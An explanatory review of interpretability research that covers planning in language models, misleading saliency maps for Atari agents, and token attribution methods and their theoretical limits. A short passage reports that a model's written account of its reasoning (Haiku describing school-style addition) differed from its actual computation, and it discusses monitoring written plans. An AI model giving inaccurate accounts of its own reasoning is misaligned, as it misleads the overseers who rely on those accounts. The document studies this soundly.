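The choice of features could have caused the failure. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by working back from a word the model had written, whereas Jacopin searched for features that directly favour rhyming words, which tends to find those that act just before the word appears. This choice can greatly change the result. In one small Qwen model, injecting one feature raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold, while injecting another raised it 33,860-fold, though still only to 0.9%.

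Jacopin therefore ran a second test that needed no features. At every layer of Gemma 2 2B, it replaced the newline's activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme. The test could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%, so the result is good evidence against a plan stored at the newline in that model. It doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere, and Jacopin describes the results as a boundary on the original finding, not a refutation.

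Ma and Rui's results agree, since the newline had little effect in any of their small models. But size alone doesn't explain where the effect appears. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model lacked it, while Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect in Gemma2 9B. Differences in architecture or training must matter too, and nobody has isolated which ones.

The dispute over whether models with around 1 billion parameters plan is mostly about how to define planning. These models plan if responding to a change at the last word counts, but there is little evidence that they choose a rhyming word before starting the line. Much of the disagreement about backward planning may come from differences between tests. Model size explains part of the remaining disagreement, because larger models usually did better on the same test.

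Results from couplets may also overstate how far ahead models plan. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) likewise reports that information about future tokens fades quickly with distance in Llama and Qwen models. These tests cover only exact words, so a model might still represent the general topic of a later passage.

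### A larger model and a model that reads images

The best evidence from a larger model concerns the same couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method for translating activations into words on Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activations at the newline mentioned a rabbit. They edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and converted both the original and the edited version back into activations. They then steered the model with the difference between the two, only at the newline token.

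When steered, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as a mouse in the house of a cat. The team suggests that the plan may be spread over several tokens or have more effect at a different layer.

This result supports forward planning in a much more capable model, but it comes from only one couplet. That couplet had been public since March 2025, and Opus 4.6 normally completed it with the same line as Haiku. The model may have seen the couplet in training, so the activations at the newline could reflect memory instead of a new plan. Repeating the test on unpublished couplets would show whether the model also plans when it cannot have memorized the line.

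Planning is a different problem for models that read images, because a picture doesn't specify the order in which to describe its parts. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, chooses what to name next. They showed it a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked it, for example, to name the letter inside every star.

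The researchers mainly studied the version with 8 billion parameters. At the word "star" in the question, a few attention heads compare the request with the image and mark the panels that fit. Other heads carry this information to the point where the answer begins, and a third group reads the letter. To test the first step, the researchers copied in the output of 16 heads from a run with a different image and question. In 85.9% of cases, the model then gave the letter that its own image showed at the location selected in the other run, which indicates that the copied output carried a location rather than a finished answer.

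When there are several stars, the model must also keep track of which letters it has already given. Its internal state at the comma after each answer marks how far along the strip it has got. Gandikota and colleagues copied this state into a run that had not yet written any letters. When they did this at the most effective layer, the second run began with the first matching panel after the copied position in 98.4% of cases.

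The mechanism differs from the one in Sokoban, where the agent's memory lets it keep improving the same plan. In a transformer, what the model computes at one token in a given layer can affect later tokens only at higher layers. If the model updated a single running record after each answer, each update would have to happen at least one layer above the last, and the model would soon run out of layers. Qwen3-VL instead recomputes its position at every token from the answers it has already written.

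This result shows that an internal state guides a sequence of outputs, and the same groups of heads appeared in versions with 2 to 32 billion parameters. But the planning is modest, because the model takes the nearest remaining panel after the cursor and the task never requires it to change an earlier answer to make a later one possible.

### Do language models compare their options?

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Haiku clearly acts on its plan in the carrot couplet, because changing the planned word changed the line. It only partly meets the condition of forming plans. The Sokoban probes could decode a whole route, square by square, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found the planned last word of the line but not the words leading up to it.

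The second condition is the hardest to establish. Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at once, and suppressing one led the model to use the other, so it was representing alternatives. But this doesn't show that it had predicted how each line would turn out and preferred one, because the stronger feature could simply have prevailed. None of the rhyme studies demonstrated an equivalent of the Sokoban network's mechanism for rejecting routes that would fail.

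A suitable experiment would give a model two possible rhymes and make one fail later, for instance by adding a rule that the line must not mention animals. If the model evaluates its options, the features for "rabbit" should weaken before it starts the line. Researchers would then have to change the model's internal prediction that "rabbit" breaks the rule, without directly changing the features for "rabbit", and see whether the model returned to that word.

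Board games offer a more direct comparison with Sokoban. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train three language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe. Training greatly improved the models' choice of moves and, in the model studied most closely, made the stage of the game much more prominent in the activations. Strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, remained weakly represented, and probes could detect them no better after training than before.

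The models also treated equivalent boards inconsistently, choosing the corresponding move only a little more than half the time when Nagar and Tan rotated or reflected a board. This fits a collection of learned patterns better than a general search through possible moves.

But the study didn't look for a search directly. It measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the models wrote out their reasoning, so it would have missed any comparison of moves that happened during that reasoning. The models were also very small, and Nagar and Tan tested only concepts they had specified and a few patterns that emerged from the data. The result gives some reason to doubt that small models evaluate alternatives, but it doesn't show that larger ones never do.

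Sokoban agents and language models can both represent something about the future that affects what they do now, but language models have shown this less consistently and mostly for single words and short phrases. The mechanism also differs. In Sokoban agents, planned routes grow across a board, while in language models a few attention heads carry a rhyme or a location between tokens. The rhyme experiments have not tested whether language models evaluate plans by their predicted consequences.

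### Plans that models write down

A model that reasons in writing can list several moves, work out the reply to each and choose among them. This is planning in an ordinary sense, but it isn't evidence of a plan hidden in the activations. Each written step becomes part of the model's input, and a person monitoring the model can read it too.

The searches that language models write out can also help their play less than they appear to. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the moves that models considered in writing while playing four-in-a-row. The models looked less far ahead than people did. Once the analysis accounted for how many options a model considered, how far ahead it looked explained no additional variation in performance. In people, skill at the game depends mainly on looking further ahead.

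This does not show that the models' internal planning is equally shallow, because a model's written account can differ from the computation behind its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Its features had instead estimated the total along one path and computed the last digit along another.

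## Heatmaps that misled about Atari agents

Researchers have often explained why Atari agents act as they do by laying heatmaps called saliency maps over the game screen. Like Haiku's account of its arithmetic, these explanations can differ from the computation behind an action. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that hardly any of them came with a further test. They tested three that seemed popular by changing the game, and all three did badly.

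### Three ways to compute a heatmap

The oldest approach uses the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's output. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, describe it for an agent that estimates Q(s, a), the future reward it expects if it takes action a on screen s. Near a particular screen s₀,

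Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

Each entry of w is one pixel's score. If a pixel scores 0.2, brightening it by 0.01 raises the estimate by about 0.002. The method takes little compute, but it describes only the effects of very small changes, and the resulting maps are often too scattered for people to interpret.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small region at a time instead. Let I be the current frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is strongest at the pixel (i, j) and fades with distance. The altered frame is

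I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where ⊙ multiplies matching pixels. The region's score is

S(i, j) = ½ |u(I) − u(I′)|²

where u is the list of raw action scores that the network turns into probabilities. If blurring the ball changes the scores of two actions from (2, 1) to (1, 1.5), the ball's region gets ½ (1² + 0.5²), or 0.625. Replacing u with the critic's value estimate gives a separate map for the critic.

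Iyer and colleagues' own method removes whole objects. It finds them by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paints one over with the background colour to make a new screen s_o, and computes

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

Suppose the estimate is 8. If removing a pellet lowers it to 5, the pellet scores +3, and if removing a ghost raises it to 12, the ghost scores −4. These maps are easier to read because they show which objects are good and which are bad. But when Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people whether a set of object maps belonged to a Ms. Pac-Man clip they had just watched, the answers were right only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

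### What researchers read into the maps

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues saw the critic's map light up at the far left of the wall and stay lit for about 70 frames, and concluded that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode". In Pong, the map showed little besides the agent's own paddle, so they inferred that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent.

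They did check the method in one experiment, by giving agents a cue that the maps should reveal. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and encoded the expert's likeliest move in a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. For control agents, those pixels held random values. The two groups were indistinguishable in play, but their maps clearly differed in all three games tested. Thirty-one students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout. The share who picked the control agent as more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% once they saw the maps.

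This is good evidence that a blur map can show when an agent relies heavily on one spot on the screen. It doesn't support claims about tunnels or aiming, which concern what the agent has learned about the game.

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about game agents. Those 11 papers made 46 claims, all of which treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also explained the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 were supported by further experiments. For one of those three, researchers suspected from the maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so they put an extra pellet right beside it, which the agent ignored.

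Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One paper claimed that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Another said a racing agent was celebrating early, because the heatmap's bright region had moved from the cars to the mileage counter. Atrey and colleagues recommend that anyone making such a claim specify which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result.

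### Changing the game instead of the picture

A game keeps an internal state, such as the position of every brick, and draws the screen from it. Blurring part of the screen after the game has drawn it can create an image that no game state would produce, such as a wall with one smudged brick. The agent never trained on such images, so its reaction to them may reveal little about how it normally plays.

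If a researcher moves the brick in the game's state instead, the game draws a proper screen. The researcher can choose a change that preserves the idea under test, such as moving a tunnel from the left side to the right. The game can also continue after the change, so the agent's behaviour can be used as evidence. Atrey and colleagues did this with Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games whose state researchers can edit, and computed all three kinds of map.

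If a Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the tunnel should stay bright on the heatmap wherever it is. Shifting the bricks left made the tunnel less bright, and shifting them right made it brighter. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern. The brightness evidently depended partly on the tunnel's location.

This counts against the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels, but it doesn't show that the agent never aims at them. The team compared maps here rather than where the agent sent the ball. An agent that always dug on one side in training might well have learned to exploit tunnels only on that side, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right.

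Amidar resembles Pac-Man, and in the heatmaps its displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorized route. The team reset the score to zero every so often, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, yet the score stayed about as bright in the heatmaps as before.

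With object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so one explained at most about 7.5% of the variation in the other. Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations are statistically insignificant, but in their table all are significant except the one for the frozen score. The correlations are weak either way.

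The map correctly showed that the agent relied on the score, since altering the score hurt the agent's performance. But the map looked much the same whether the agent was doing well or dying, so nobody could tell from it what the agent was using the score for.

Enemies in Amidar seemed brighter in the heatmaps when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. In the blur maps, this pattern was modest during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the team moved the enemies, the pattern mostly vanished, and only one enemy became slightly brighter as it approached. In the object maps, the correlations after such moves were all between −0.063 and 0.039. The pattern in ordinary play was probably caused by something else that tends to occur when an enemy is close.

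Three hypotheses about two games are too few to establish how often saliency maps mislead, and the team chose behaviours that looked interesting or were already popular. They appropriately conclude only that the maps are good for suggesting explanations, which then need to be tested separately.

### Doubts that began with photographs

Researchers had already found problems with saliency maps for image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so it could only memorize the labels.

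Plain gradients and GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Someone debugging a bird classifier with it could therefore have seen a crisp outline of a bird even if the network had learned nothing.

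Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images might explain why maps from trained and untrained networks looked similar. If a photograph contains one centred object, even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object, so both maps could be right. They joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by one of them. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso on the trained network but both pictures on an untrained one.

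So Guided Backprop's failure on the check may not mean the method is flawed, but the objection doesn't show that saliency maps in general are reliable. If nearly every method can pass a suitably designed check, passing it is weak evidence that a map is correct. Yona and Greenfeld draw much the same conclusion.

Adebayo and colleagues could change the network, and Yona and Greenfeld could compose artificial pictures. In the experiments on games, researchers could also change the game state that produced the picture and watch what the agent did next.

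### A buzzsaw detector that passed the test

"Understanding RL Vision" (2020) used a related technique on an agent trained to play CoinRun and reached a conclusion that held up. The agent had trained on enough different levels to develop interpretable features, and the paper examined how those features affected its value estimate.

They applied a method called integrated gradients to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Let A(x) be the layer's activations on screen x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that the value estimate is V(x) = F(A(x)). The attribution is

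A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

This adds up the gradients as the activations grow from zero to their actual level. Suppose there is a single activation a = 3 and F(a) is the smaller of a and 1. The plain gradient at 3 is zero, so the activation would seem not to matter. The integral is 1/3, because F rises only over the first third of the path, and multiplying by 3 gives 1, which is exactly how much the activation contributed. In general, the attributions add up to V(x) − F(0).

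The resulting maps showed a direction in the layer that seemed to detect buzzsaws and usually lowered the value estimate. On one screen, however, the buzzsaw feature raised the estimate at one position and lowered it at an adjacent one, and the researchers could only guess why.

They then edited the next layer's weights so that it ignored the buzzsaw direction, and did the same for enemies moving left in another copy of the agent. Each agent played 10,000 levels. The table shows the share of levels each agent failed, by cause.

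| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Deaths by buzzsaw rose about 34-fold, while other failures barely changed. The enemy edit was less precise, perhaps because enemies can change direction. The last row shows that the original agent failed far more often when it couldn't see buzzsaws than the edited agent did, so the edited agent must still have had some other way of detecting them.

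The researchers checked this result by intervention, which makes it more credible than most of the claims in the survey. The better-looking method alone would not make it credible, because Adebayo and colleagues had found that integrated gradients can leave a recognizable outline of the original picture even after much of the network has been randomized. Langosco and colleagues' attribution map of their CoinRun critic could also have misled people, since it highlighted an end wall that the agent walked straight through.

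### Later tests on game agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five saliency-map methods on agents for four Atari games. They first repeated the test with random weights. Most methods passed, but the blur maps depended little on the output layer, which most directly affects the agent's choice. The blur formula counts changes in every action's score. When the team counted only changes in the chosen action's score, the problem largely disappeared.

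They then hid the whole screen and uncovered it about 1.2% at a time, starting with the pixels that each map ranked highest. If a map is accurate, the network's output for the original action should recover quickly. No method did well in every version of this test. The methods that painted regions black did best when the hidden pixels were black, and poorly when the hidden pixels were random noise.

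In one version with noise, randomly generated maps narrowly beat all the methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Changing how two of the methods altered the image put them ahead again, but they then did about as badly as random maps when the hidden pixels were black. Tests on image classifiers have the same weakness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that their results depend on what replaces the removed pixels and how much is removed at once.

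Maps can also disagree because they measure different things. The SARFA method isolates what matters to the chosen action, and Huber and colleagues saw no SARFA map that highlighted the displayed score, though maps from the other methods often did. The score can help an agent predict reward without helping it choose a move, although in Amidar it evidently affected the moves too.

A heatmap can highlight the right objects and still mislead researchers about an agent's strategy. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes Pong agents whose heatmaps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of players trying to get the ball past an opponent. When the researchers hid the opponent, which would make the game easier for a human, the agents could no longer return the ball. They had probably learned to use the opponent's paddle as a guide to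 the ball's position, because that paddle follows the ball.

People shown saliency maps have made similar mistakes about agents' goals. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), only five users of SARFA maps identified three or more goals correctly, compared with 44 users of the most successful type of explanation. SARFA users also tended to mistake one goal for another consistently, most of all when the agent was trying to lose a life. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) cites an earlier study in which adding saliency maps to a summary of important game moments gave people no further help. The students in Greydanus and colleagues' study did benefit from the maps, but they only had to notice a few suspicious pixels.

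Practice seems to have changed slowly. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still typically make maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) is one of two projects from 2026 that try to make heatmaps easier to check. It rebuilds the Atari console, whose workings are all known, so that gradients can pass through it. In Space Invaders, the ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen was zero, as if the joystick did nothing. The joystick does move the cannon, but the cannon's position is a whole number that selects a column of the screen, and an ordinary gradient can't pass through that choice. A smoothed version of the calculation correctly attributed all the influence to the cannon. The team has so far explained only the console,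 not an agent playing on it.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain the decisions of three agents in Crafter, a survival game. The model could use several tools, including SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed to a decision. Their method then tests the draft explanation claim by claim. If the draft attributes a decision to the presence of iron, for example, the method can remove the iron from the game state and check whether the agent acts differently.

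Explanations were scored by how well another language model could use them to predict what the agent would do in edited game states. When the new method tested its draft explanations, 46% of the predictions were right, compared with 17% without the tests, 18% when the model reflected on its draft without testing it, and 20% for the best rival method. An ordinary language model's explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions based on them were right. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the method checks its claims with the same state-editing tool used for scoring.

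## Heatmaps and attribution in language and multimodal models

Heatmaps of language models colour words instead of pixels, based on scores from a calculation called token attribution. People use them to debug errors, look for bias and find out which passage of a document an answer came from. Like the Atari maps, they often look convincing but can be unreliable. In a recent test on two widely used models, standard attribution methods sometimes did no better than random scores.

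### How to score a word

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to the score a language model gives a possible next token.

Gradient methods start from the token's embedding xᵢ, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. A common score multiplies the embedding by the gradient:

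score = ∇ᵢf · xᵢ

If the embedding is (2, 1) and the gradient is (0.3, −0.1), the token scores 0.5. As with pixels, the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Words add a difficulty, because a slightly altered embedding of "cat" usually doesn't represent any word.

Deletion methods remove a token and measure how far the model's output f falls. If the probability of "Paris" drops from 0.9 to 0.3 when "France" is removed, then "France" scores 0.6. But if the text mentions France twice, deleting only one mention may change nothing, and both would score zero even though the answer depends on them.

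The method that needs the least computation uses the attention weights the model has already computed. Each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can attend to. These weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply, so a token with a large weight can still contribute very little to the head's output.

An attribution score also depends on what people want to explain. After "A report about the Impressionists", a model may continue with "has" because a verb fits there and because "report" is singular. To isolate the second reason, Ferrando and colleagues suggest explaining the difference between the model's scores for "has" and "have". *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model writing the French word "noir". The words it has just written may explain why "noir" comes next, but the word "black" in the prompt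 explains its meaning. Both heatmaps are valid, but a reader who doesn't know what each one explains could easily misinterpret them.

Deleting a word, like blurring part of a game screen, produces an input unlike those the model was trained on. "The film was dull" becomes "The was dull", and methods that blank out a word's embedding create an input that no text would produce. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore calls an attribution faithful only for a stated set of changes. The scores must predict the effects of those changes, and the changed inputs must be of a kind that appeared in training. Hiding words during training is one way to meet the second condition, but it doesn't help with models that already exist.

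Replacing "France" with "Italy" would be closer to moving a brick in Breakout, because the sentence stays natural and a researcher can predict that the answer will change to "Rome".

### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019, many researchers treated attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption on small networks that read a text in both directions and then used a single set of attention weights to combine the results.

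They first compared the attention weights with gradients, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across their datasets. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.79. The correlation was probably lower in the first network because it had already mixed information from neighbouring words, so the weight on a position no longer applied to a single word.

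Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights. On one negative film review, the network had attended strongly to the word "waste". They constructed weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01, where 0 means negative. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed that output by only 0.006. They argued that if such different heatmaps go with the same prediction, nobody should treat one of them as the reason for it.

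Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the parts of a network that compute its attention weights are trained together with the rest. Jain and Wallace had overridden those weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any real network would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

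Some of the datasets were poor tests too. On one set of news articles, a network forced to attend equally to every word scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for the normal network. The network hardly needs its attention weights on that dataset, so shuffling them can't show much about attention.

For a stricter test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions ŷ while moving their attention α as far away as possible. Training minimized

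TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ KL(α′ ‖ α)

where the marks denote the new network, TVD and KL measure how far apart the predictions and the attention weights are, and λ sets the balance between the two. They found such networks, though their attention differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's hand-made weights did.

They then gave the weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. If the original weights were arbitrary, the alternatives should have been equally useful. On film reviews, the simple network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternatives. The original weights also gave clearly better results on two of the other three datasets, and on the last there was practically no difference.

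Both sides were partly right, because attention weights contain information about which words matter but don't identify the cause of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves found the evidence of weak correlations convincing and warned against looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation".

Those networks had one layer of attention, whereas a modern language model has hundreds of attention heads. Other experiments had suggested that punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" help language models use context. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) made four small transformers attend 16–24% more to these tokens, but GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model used context no better than before. The result is tentative because they confirmed the increase only for tokens five places away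 but looked for benefits at much longer distances.

### Attribution compared with random scores

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested eight attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks included judging film reviews, answering questions and writing short biographies.

They blanked words at random, with probabilities based on each word's score, instead of deleting a fixed set. A word with a score of 0.8 had an 80% chance of being kept. If the scores are accurate, the model's output should change little when high-scoring words tend to be kept and a lot when they tend to be blanked.

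An earlier version of this test had a serious flaw. Methods that gave higher scores on average kept more words, which made the output easier to preserve. On one set of film reviews, random scores beat six of the seven methods tested, because they kept about 80 words per review while those six kept between 8 and 21. To correct this, Huang and Chan raised each method's scores sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that

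(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words and π is the share of words that should survive. Every method then kept the same share on average. They repeated the test with π from 5% to 95% and combined the results. Higher is better in both tests:

| Test | Random scores | Worst method | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep high-scoring words, one model | 0.427 | 0.459 | 0.505 |
| Keep high-scoring words, other model | 0.365 | 0.419 | 0.467 |
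| Remove high-scoring words, one model | 0.779 | 0.761 | 0.919 |
| Remove high-scoring words, other model | 0.499 | 0.490 | 0.520 |

All eight methods beat random scores when the high-scoring words were kept, but the results were mixed when those words were removed. Huang and Chan's own method did best in both removal tests. Even the successful methods generally had an advantage only when more than half the words remained. Huang and Chan couldn't tell whether this was because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all or because the methods rank the top words wrongly.

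One review was negative because of the phrase "very little positive". Several methods highlighted "positive" or words near it but not the full phrase. Someone checking such a heatmap might wrongly conclude that the model had misread the review.

One of the eight methods, ReAGent, uses a second language model to replace words with plausible alternatives, which should produce more natural text. It came last in both tests that kept high-scoring words. These tests weren't a fair test of natural replacements, because Huang and Chan ran ReAGent with reduced settings to save computing time and evaluated every method by blanking words.

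Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, got more encouraging results by learning which attention heads to trust. Averaging the weights of all the heads had worked well on some models and badly on others. They instead gave each head its own coefficient θ and scored a passage by

score = Σ θₕ aₕ

where aₕ is the attention that head h pays to the passage. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, hid 32 random selections of tokens in each, and recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed.

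The method was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. One test hid the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much less likely the answer became. The other checked whether the scores predicted the effects of hiding random combinations of sources. The learned method consistently beat both gradients and average attention, and roughly matched a much slower approach that repeats the deletions for every new answer.

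Attention can predict deletion effects quite well if researchers first measure such effects and use them to choose the heads. However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on the same task they had trained it for, and they didn't compare its scores with random ones. The method did help when a model had to answer questions from several passages, because removing the low-scoring passages improved its answers.

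Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish a passage that influenced an answer from one that supports it. A model might take a date from an unreliable paragraph and leave a better source for it unused. An accurate heatmap would highlight the unreliable paragraph, so it shouldn't be treated as a list of citations.

As with Atari agents, a plausible heatmap for a language model isn't good evidence of why the model gave its answer. But the tests that showed this in language models blanked or hid words, so they are more like uncovering parts of an Atari screen than moving objects in the game. They may understate how well attribution methods explain ordinary text.

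### Which part of the picture mattered

Vision-language models divide an image into patches and process each patch much like a word. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studied cases in which an image conflicted with what LLaVA-NeXT had learned about the world. It ranked the patches by gradient and, separately, by the attention they received from heads that favoured the image, then set the top-ranked patches to zero.

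Removing the patches selected using attention sharply increased the share of answers that agreed with the model's general knowledge, while removing those selected using gradients had a weaker effect. Attention therefore located the influential regions better in this case, but only after the researchers had picked out the relevant heads. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) also keeps the heads separate. In a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, it uses all 1,152 attention values for a region to predict the effect of removing that region.

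An unselected attention map can be badly misleading. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) shows maps with bright spots at the top of the image that are attention sinks, places that receive a lot of attention regardless of what they contain. A user could easily mistake these spots for features the model had detected.

Zeroed patches are as unnatural as blurred bricks, so it is better to change the scene itself. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changed the number of things to count, such as an animal's legs. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly for 138 of the original images but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 originals, it gave the same answer after the edit. Rewording the question as a direct instruction to count hardly helped, with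 120 of 132 answers unchanged.

The experiment tested answers rather than heatmaps, but it shows how a heatmap could mislead. If a heatmap for one of the original images highlighted the legs, the model would seem to be counting them, but the edits show that its answer hardly depended on the number of legs. Similarly, the Pong agents' heatmaps highlighted the right objects, but the agents used one of them in an unexpected way.

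*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps* uses scene edits to test written explanations instead. If a model cites seagulls as the reason for its answer, an image editor can replace them with pigeons, and a second model judges whether the answer changes as it should. The second model must also consider the rest of the image, because an unchanged answer can be reasonable if enough other evidence remains.

The same design would work for heatmaps. Researchers could make a realistic change to the brightest region and another to a random region of the same size, then compare how often each changes the answer. The results so far show that some maps predict the effect of erasing patches. They don't show whether the maps would predict the effect of changing the scene, which the Atari maps failed to do.

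### What no heatmap can guarantee

Some of the trouble is mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large class of methods can't guarantee better predictions than guessing about whether a small increase in one input would raise or lower the output.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image. When a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, a linear method scores each input separately.

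A case with one input shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be x = 1, and compare two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x above that

The models f and g both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both. A user who sees only the score can't tell the models apart, even though a slight increase in x would raise f and lower g.

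The general result is a theorem about any rule that uses the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has. The rule's worst-case probability of being right under one behaviour and its worst-case probability of being right under the other add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

The theorem assumes that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood in question and that the model could behave in many different ways outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks generally meet the second condition. But the theorem is about the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee that heatmaps are right without showing that most are wrong. Training might tend to produce networks for which the scores happen to work.

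Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attribution methods beat guessing on networks trained on eight datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients did only about as well as guessing. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did better on tables, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The study didn't include language models. Plain gradients do reliably show how a small enough change in the input affects the output, so the more elaborate methods aren't always an improvement.

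*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable across equally accurate models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. For example, two equally accurate models might use the correlated inputs A and B, with one relying more on A and the other more on B. A faithful ranking must then differ between the models, but a stable one must stay the same, and a complete one can't tie A and B. This is a problem for claims about what any good model would use, but a ranking for one particular model can still be faithful.

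One response is to score groups of inputs instead of individual ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. In the review above, this would mean scoring "very little positive" as a unit. Someone still has to choose the groups or train a model to choose them.

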